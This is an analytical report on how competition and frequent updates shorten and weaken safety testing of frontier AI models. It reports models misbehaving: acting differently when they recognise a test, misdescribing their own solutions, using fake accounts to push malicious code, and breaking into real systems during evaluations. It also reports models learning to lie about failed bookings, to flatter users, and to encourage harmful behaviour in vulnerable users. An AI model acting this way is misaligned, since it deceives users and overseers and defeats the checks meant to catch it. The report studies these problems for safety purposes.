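None of these percentages measures what drives real companies. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would. The contest therefore had to account for whatever the model's other forces didn't. The exercise does show that developers who count only part of the danger would still go much more slowly if being first earned them nothing extra.

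Adding developers increases the danger in this model too. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each new developer adds its own danger, some may do less capability research than before, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

One developer's restraint has a limited effect. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a company that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. But in Gan's example, if one developer almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would result if the same limit applied to all three.

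Developers may also speed up when safety work improves. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Similarly, in the stopping formula, better tests can lead a developer to test for less time.

### An experiment with people

These models assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps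 and earned them more immediately.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead won 100 points, and players who tied split them. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players who finished behind faced no such risk and kept what they had earned.

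The table gives a player's average points, calculated from the rules, if both players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race. Nine rounds is the expected length of a race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Player unsafe, rival safe | Player safe, rival unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

In the 10% group, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does. In the 60% and 90% groups, a player who must choose one action for the whole race does best to match the rival, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. But players could also switch actions during the race. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds would win the entire prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group. That would be worth about 99 points, so the game strongly rewarded a little unsafe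 play.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the two groups chose unsafe development about equally often. They also expected people's general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but found no clear relationship. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafely somewhat more often than the other two.

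The positive findings come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that the state of the race matters more than people's taste for risk.

The evidence on rivals' moves is suggestive, but it depends on the method. Some pairs may play less safely than others throughout, which would make the two players' choices look connected. In the registered analysis, which accounts for this possibility, the odds for a player who had just played safe rise by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in a similar analysis that does not. The smaller estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

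The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. It appears when both players had just played safe, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis (*p* = 0.048 and *p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to make another.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk varied. A direct test would need some people to play alone or for a smaller prize. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) replayed the race with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, but this doesn't show how competition affects people either. The models followed very different strategies, and the audit showed that a model could recall the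 rules well and still lose track of the state of the game.

Companies could be more careful than these players or less. A developer has lawyers, a safety team and a reputation to lose, and it takes months to decide. But it also has far more money at stake, and much of the harm from its mistakes can fall on others, whereas players in the game risked only their own points. The results make it plausible that company leaders would respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, but can't be used to estimate how often or how strongly they would do so.

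The players also saw each of their rival's moves, labelled safe or unsafe. A company sees its rival's release date but rarely knows how much testing came before it. If executives react as the players seemed to, they could cut their own testing short in response to a rival that released first only because it started testing earlier.

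## What is lost when testing is cut short

Companies announce release dates but seldom publish how long they tested a model. The most alarming figures come from employees and testers who spoke to journalists anonymously. Outside evaluators sometimes state how long they had access, but that covers only their own part of the testing.

### The record of testing windows

The claim that testing has become much shorter usually takes GPT-4 as its baseline. In April 2023, a month after the release, OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making the model safer once training had finished. It spent some of that time changing the model rather than testing it.

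In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into a single week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. According to the model's system card, outside red-teamers worked on successive versions from early March to late June, which gave them about ten weeks before the release on 13 May and about six weeks after it. This does not contradict the Post's report, because the red-teaming was separate from the company's formal tests for catastrophic dangers.

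The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from "months to days", and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the report the same day. The newspaper spoke to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they said they now had "just days" for evaluations, and under a week for o3, a reasoning model soon to be released. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

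METR had more time than some other o3 testers. OpenAI's system card for the model lists 15 days of access, though METR said it did its evaluation in a relatively short time.

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The article doesn't name the models or companies involved.

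Government institutes have published less about their schedules. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Their reports don't say how many days the testing took, but they do say that time was limited and that more of it could have widened the findings.

| Model and release | Who tested | Time before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI, including work on fixes | More than 6 months | Documented by OpenAI |
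| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside testers | 6 months | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI, for catastrophic dangers | 1 week | Anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks | Documented in the system card |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Less than a week | Anonymous sources |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Documented in the system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 4 weeks | Documented by METR |
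| Unnamed models, by July 2026 | Some testers | Days instead of weeks | Anonymous sources, Axios |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Documented by METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Documented in the system card |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Documented by METR |

None of the later periods in the table comes close to GPT-4's six months, and the documented ones for outside evaluators in 2026 are all two weeks or less. The table can't support a precise rate of decline, though, because GPT-4's six months included repairs and Apollo's three days were one evaluator's share of a larger programme. METR's access periods also went up and down, and they involve two companies.

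The evidence that competition shortened testing is weaker than the evidence that some testing periods are short. It consists mainly of what insiders told reporters about their employer's motives. Eight people are enough to take seriously, but they may not be typical, since staff who think the schedule is reasonable have little reason to contact a reporter.

### What turns up late

According to the Financial Times, a person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers need time to learn what a new model is good at and how to get the best results from it, so a fixed list of questions on the first day may miss much of what it can do.

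The stopping formula gives a rough estimate of how the chance of finding an ability depends on the length of testing. If testers have the same chance of finding a particular ability each week and need two months on average, they have about an 11% chance of finding it within one week, 22% within 15 days and 95% within six months. One person's recollection can't establish the true rate, and a larger team might have found the ability sooner. But if the average was anywhere near two months, a team with only a week would probably have missed it.

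More capable models may need longer tests because they can do longer tasks. The safety researcher annawang (2026) argues in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that some problems are hard to bring out in a short period, such as those involving many agents working together, long tasks or a model's memory of earlier work. She proposes a compulsory waiting period of 10 days that could rise to 90.

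Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours. A tester with 14 days of continuous access could run a task of that length only eight times in a row. If all eight attempts failed, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Running many attempts at once would solve this, but testers often can't. Axios reports that researchers frequently share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its limit on requests.

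A short testing period limits the range of risks an evaluator can cover. For Opus 5.5, METR used its 10 business days to run five tasks, all chosen to show how the model might affect AI research. An evaluator with little time has to decide in advance which dangers matter most, and it won't find the ones it didn't think of.

### What clean results can rule out

The rule that *n* clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 3/*n* comes from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability *q* each time, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

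(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small *q*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*nq*</sup>, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still consistent | Failures at that rate in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

A model that passes ten thousand tests without a failure could still fail as many as 300,000 times in a billion similar uses, though the true number could be zero. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since a company could tolerate 300,000 clumsy answers but not 300,000 usable instructions for making a pathogen.

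Halving the testing time doubles the lowest failure rate that a clean record can rule out. A tester who can do 100 runs a day will complete about 13,000 in six months of working days and 500 in one working week. If no run fails, the six-month test rules out failure rates above 0.023%, while the one-week test rules out only those above 0.6%. To match the six-month result in one week, the tester would need to do 26 times as many runs a day.

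The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a company runs each of 100 prompts 100 times and gets no failures. If failure depends mostly on the prompt, those 10,000 runs are closer to 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer to 3% than to 0.03%. A hurried team will be tempted to repeat prompts, because repetition is easy to automate and writing prompts that differ in ways that matter takes thought.

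### Earlier versions and late system cards

Some of the Financial Times's sources complained that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions of its models than the ones it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched, which outsiders can't check without access to both.

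A report can be out of date even when the tested snapshot closely matches the released model. METR wrote its observations for the Mythos 5.2 system card nearly seven weeks before the model's release. In that time, it finished a broader study with much more internal information, and it directs readers to that study for its fuller view. The system card therefore carried an older, less complete assessment than the one METR had by release day.

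A developer can also skip a test and cite an older model's result instead, which TechBriefly lists among the testers' concerns about OpenAI. The Financial Times gave an example involving fine-tuning, or further training on specialised material, which can reveal what a determined misuser might get from a model. OpenAI had said it would test specially fine-tuned versions of its models for potential misuse. But according to the newspaper, OpenAI's report on o3-mini relied on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, an older and less capable model, and OpenAI had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after the same fine-tuning.

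Outsiders learn about most of these choices from the system card, so when the card is late, they cannot judge the testing while the model is new. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro public on 25 March 2025 and published its system card, which Google calls a model card, about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said it had tested the model and had not published a card because the release was experimental. Outside experts criticised how little information the first version of the card contained about dangerous abilities.

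Like Google, OpenAI and xAI have released models without publishing a system card at the time. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card 87 days after launch, and some of the red-teaming it describes took place when the model was already in public use. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model.

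A company may have run its safety tests even if it hasn't published a model card. Writing the card takes work, which a team may put off when a launch is close, and publishing it late loses the company almost no sales. This is also why a late card is a useful warning sign. If a developer won't delay a launch by a few weeks to publish its test results, outsiders may reasonably wonder whether it would have delayed the launch if the results had been bad.

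### Access on the company's terms

Almost all outside testing before release depends on the developer's consent. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thinks short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from this dependence. An evaluator that demands another month, or publishes an embarrassing result, may not get access to the next model.

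The terms of METR's agreements can vary a lot, even with one company. For a review METR published in October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It used neither power, and METR kept all its conclusions. For a later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether the missing material mattered. It did matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

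Competition therefore limits what evaluators can publish as well as how long they have to test. The second study gives METR's main conclusions and describes what is missing, but readers can't check the reasoning. The older terms looked worse as written, but the text published under them had nothing removed.

Outside evaluators don't decide on releases, and a company's own testers may have little influence either if the launch date is set before they finish. One of the Washington Post's sources said that OpenAI had planned the GPT-4o launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. A team that knows the date is fixed may hesitate to report a result that is worrying but not conclusive.

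### Why developers say they need less time

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its testing schedules were shorter because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to TechBriefly.

Automation allows developers to run many more tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with Astra, and a person spending ten minutes reading each one would have needed more than four working years. If a type of failure never appeared in that many independent runs, OpenAI could rule out rates above about 55 in a million, provided its monitor would have caught every case. Six months of testing in 2023 may well have produced fewer useful runs than a week does now.

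Automation may not replace the slow exploration that uncovered GPT-4's abilities after two months. An automated test checks for something that somebody has already thought to look for. Automated red-teaming goes further, and it did find new jailbreaks in Astra, but it still searches for a type of failure that its designers have described. Developers could use the hours that automation saves to let people explore, or they could release earlier. Their choice depends on how much they would lose by delaying.

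Developers can also test throughout training, so that only the last checks remain when the model is finished. The GPT-4o red-teamers began more than two months before launch. Some evaluators want to go further, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, long before its public release. Earlier testing addresses much of the complaint about short final testing periods, but outsiders need access during training, and someone must repeat the important tests on the final version.

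Finally, as developers say, a small change to a tested model generally needs less testing than a new model, but it is hard to know in advance whether a change is small. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made ChatGPT too flattering.

These replies would be more convincing if developers published how many tests they ran, on which versions, and what they dropped for lack of time. UK AISI's admission that it could not finish some of its tests of Astra is more informative than the length of its testing window.

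### When the model recognises the test

Extra time helps only if the tests measure how the model would behave in real use. The 43% figure for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that a judge scored 6 or more on a scale of 1 to 10, in a process where one AI system examines another's internal workings. The share was 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5, as cheema notes.

A model's awareness that it is being tested would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked for a difference in behaviour. She gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

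She calls the work very tentative, because it took a couple of days and used one artificial environment. Both conditions were tests, so we can't infer from either rate how Fable 5.2 behaves with customers. But a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the rate in the other condition by a factor of about five. The change also appeared between two versions with nearly the same number, which weakens the argument that small updates need little testing.

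She found more problems when she read the transcripts. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat so rarely that she first suspected the graders' few reports of cheating were false alarms. The transcripts showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. Reading transcripts closely takes time, and a team with three days for testing may accept the good score without doing it.

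Test recognition also makes the 3/*n* rule unreliable. Suppose a model recognises 99 of every 100 tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 10,000 clean runs, only 100 then measure how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The highest failure rate consistent with those 100 runs is 3%, a hundred times the 0.03% a tester would calculate from all 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results can't set an upper limit on that rate, however many runs there are.

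UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in an environment that turned out to have real internet access, and the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones behaved better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Running the same test for another month wouldn't settle that, because more clean runs would be expected under either explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

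### Worn-out tests and missing methods

A benchmark that every strong model passes can't show how dangerous the next one is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Spending longer on the same tests with the same model would not have made Anthropic more confident in that rating.

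New tests take money as well as time. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws on a market where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

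Evaluators have to develop new tests between releases. If an evaluator learns of a model ten days before launch, it can run the tests it already has, but it can't build and check a new set of week-long tasks. Longer testing windows would help a little, and steady funding would probably help more.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model better behaved or just taught it to score well on the benchmarks. She worries that it is premature to talk about outside auditors verifying safety while companies don't make claims clear enough to verify.

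Some problems also stay hidden because nobody looks in the right place. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. An outside partner's tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for months by the time Anthropic found the incident.

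Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious. A few more weeks of testing in January would not necessarily have revealed the incident, since the evidence was already in the company's files, and an outside evaluator's request for records did more to uncover it than time did.

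In the August risk report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help block chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so here too, time alone was not enough to find the problem.

### Would more weeks have been enough?

METR's review of the same risk report helps separate time from the other limits, because the reviewers were not working towards a launch. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three months later, on 20 October.

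Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

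If a method would produce a reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, using it for longer adds little. If Anthropic's methods were like this, another month of testing before release would not have fixed the main problem with its case. The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited also gets weaker with each new model, so better methods will have to replace it fairly soon.

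However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. For it, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models or question staff at length. A longer, deeper investigation might have found better evidence of safety, or evidence of danger. The review therefore shows that the reviewers would have needed more than extra time, but it can't show that time was unimportant.

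An earlier case supports this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and vague questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Waiting had helped, but some of the new evidence existed only because people were using the model.

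More access further changed the evaluators' assessment. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The stated aim was to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own. In November, METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

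That finding and the October review concern different dangers, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the effect of access. But the finding does suggest that an evaluator who can see internal records may notice things that ten days of sending requests to a model would not reveal. METR has also tried assessing risks independently of release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it spent a month assessing how AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control.

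Even employee-like access left many questions unresolved. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

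## When models are updated from user feedback

Training a model on its users' reactions changes what the model is rewarded for, and each update produces a version that nobody has tested. If updates are frequent, testers have little time for each one. Training on usage data can therefore weaken testing even when developers are not racing to launch a new model. The best-studied risk is sycophancy, in which a model flatters people or agrees with them when it should correct them.

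### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small changes separately, combine them, and then evaluate the result.

The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

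OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those comments, but released it because users had responded well.

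OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some people therefore had the faulty version for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

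*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the winning version HH, and users in the live comparison were more likely to return to it daily. According to OpenAI's account, its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

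The version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also too flattering, but the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It said problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the live comparison looked good and the only evidence of the problems was testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

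### Why the checks did not stop it

None of these accounts suggests that testers ran out of time. More weeks of the same automated tests would probably have produced the same good scores, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was developing its own test, so a delay would have helped if the company had used it to finish that test.

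Ten days before the update, OpenAI also removed mass manipulation from the risks its safety framework required it to assess before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. That category covered large-scale persuasion, so assessing it might not have revealed that a chatbot flattered individual users.

The missing test doesn't fully explain the release, because staff had noticed a problem without it. OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to users' reactions. Those reactions were poor evidence on this point because people may well prefer a model that flatters them. Users' ratings had also helped to train the update, so a live comparison based on similar reactions could not independently check the effects of that training.

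The accounts don't connect the April decision to any rival's release, but competition did affect OpenAI's goals for ChatGPT later that year. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal makes it harder to reject an update that brings people back every day.

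### Experiments on training for approval

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed, and users could not see the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

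In another setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others suitable advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The simulations show that a model can learn these habits, but they don't measure how often feedback from real users would produce them.

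In a Meta study with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and compared them on at least a million prompts each.

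| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts. Users rarely reward even valid refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised them. The chatbot said "bye" more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the version with the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

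In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models won at most 57.5% of comparisons with their original versions, but harmful content increased on 18 of 20 measures. Some increases were small. One model's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, for example, while the other's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. On the remaining two measures, disinformation in the first model's social media posts became less common.

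Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training on preferences makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In the simplest case, the model initially agrees with probability *p*, and agreeing earns a reward that is higher than the reward for correcting the user by *d*. If *β* is the strength of the training, the new probability of agreeing is

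*p*e<sup>*βd*</sup> / (*p*e<sup>*βd*</sup> + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20% and *βd* is 1, agreement rises to 40%. Doubling the strength of the training raises it to 65%. A model that initially agrees 0.1% of the time would still agree less than 1% of the time with the stronger training. A mild user preference for agreement therefore matters most where the model is already inclined to agree. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop it from rising. In this simple case the penalty is *d*, but to apply it a developer needs to know when the user is wrong.

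### How much comes from users

A model can become sycophantic before it learns from anyone's ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from fixed, public datasets, so the results may not apply to training on feedback from a product's own users.

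Who gives the ratings also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%, a gap of about 9 points. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap grew to 23 points. In a dataset designed to collect diverse values from annotators in five countries, the annotators slightly favored the less agreeable answer to such claims. Product users giving quick ratings probably have more in common with Chatbot Arena's voters than with these annotators.

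Usage data can also increase sycophancy without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Newer models are still sycophantic. Experts who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. But the blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the Russian journalist Губайловский reports that Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared,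 but that the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they were wrong. These findings don't show how much of the sycophancy comes from training on user feedback.

### What a test every few hours can catch

Cursor updates its model every five hours and runs an automated check before each update. A check like this can catch a large, sudden fault in anything it measures. If an update raised the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 20%, for example, testing each version on about 200 prompts would usually be enough to detect the increase.

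Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose each update instead adds 0.2 percentage points, and the company compares every version with the previous one on 10,000 prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual level of statistical significance, the rise must be at least

2.8 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

More than nine in ten updates would pass. After a week, or about 34 updates, the rate would have risen from 10% to almost 17%. If the company instead compared each version with the one from the start of the week, it would probably notice the rise after about six updates, or 30 hours.

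Adding more measures also causes more false alarms. With 50 independent measures, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the check would stop 72% of harmless updates. The company could require stronger evidence before stopping an update, but then it would miss more real faults.

Comparing models on live users takes a lot of data because few users react to responses. Even with a million prompts for each of Meta's versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise in heart reactions ran from about 1% to 19%.

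Some effects of a model also appear only after the next version has replaced it. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. In eight days, a company that updated its model every five hours would have replaced it 38 times, and would struggle to work out which version had driven people away or made them too dependent. Tests with human participants, such as those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), can measure how a model changes people's beliefs and decisions, but recruiting and observing participants takes far longer than five hours.

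### Making frequent updates safer

Regression tests check whether an update has made existing behaviour worse. A fixed set of these tests helps most if the company compares each new version with one it has tested thoroughly. The company should also keep the test prompts out of training, or the model may improve only on those prompts.

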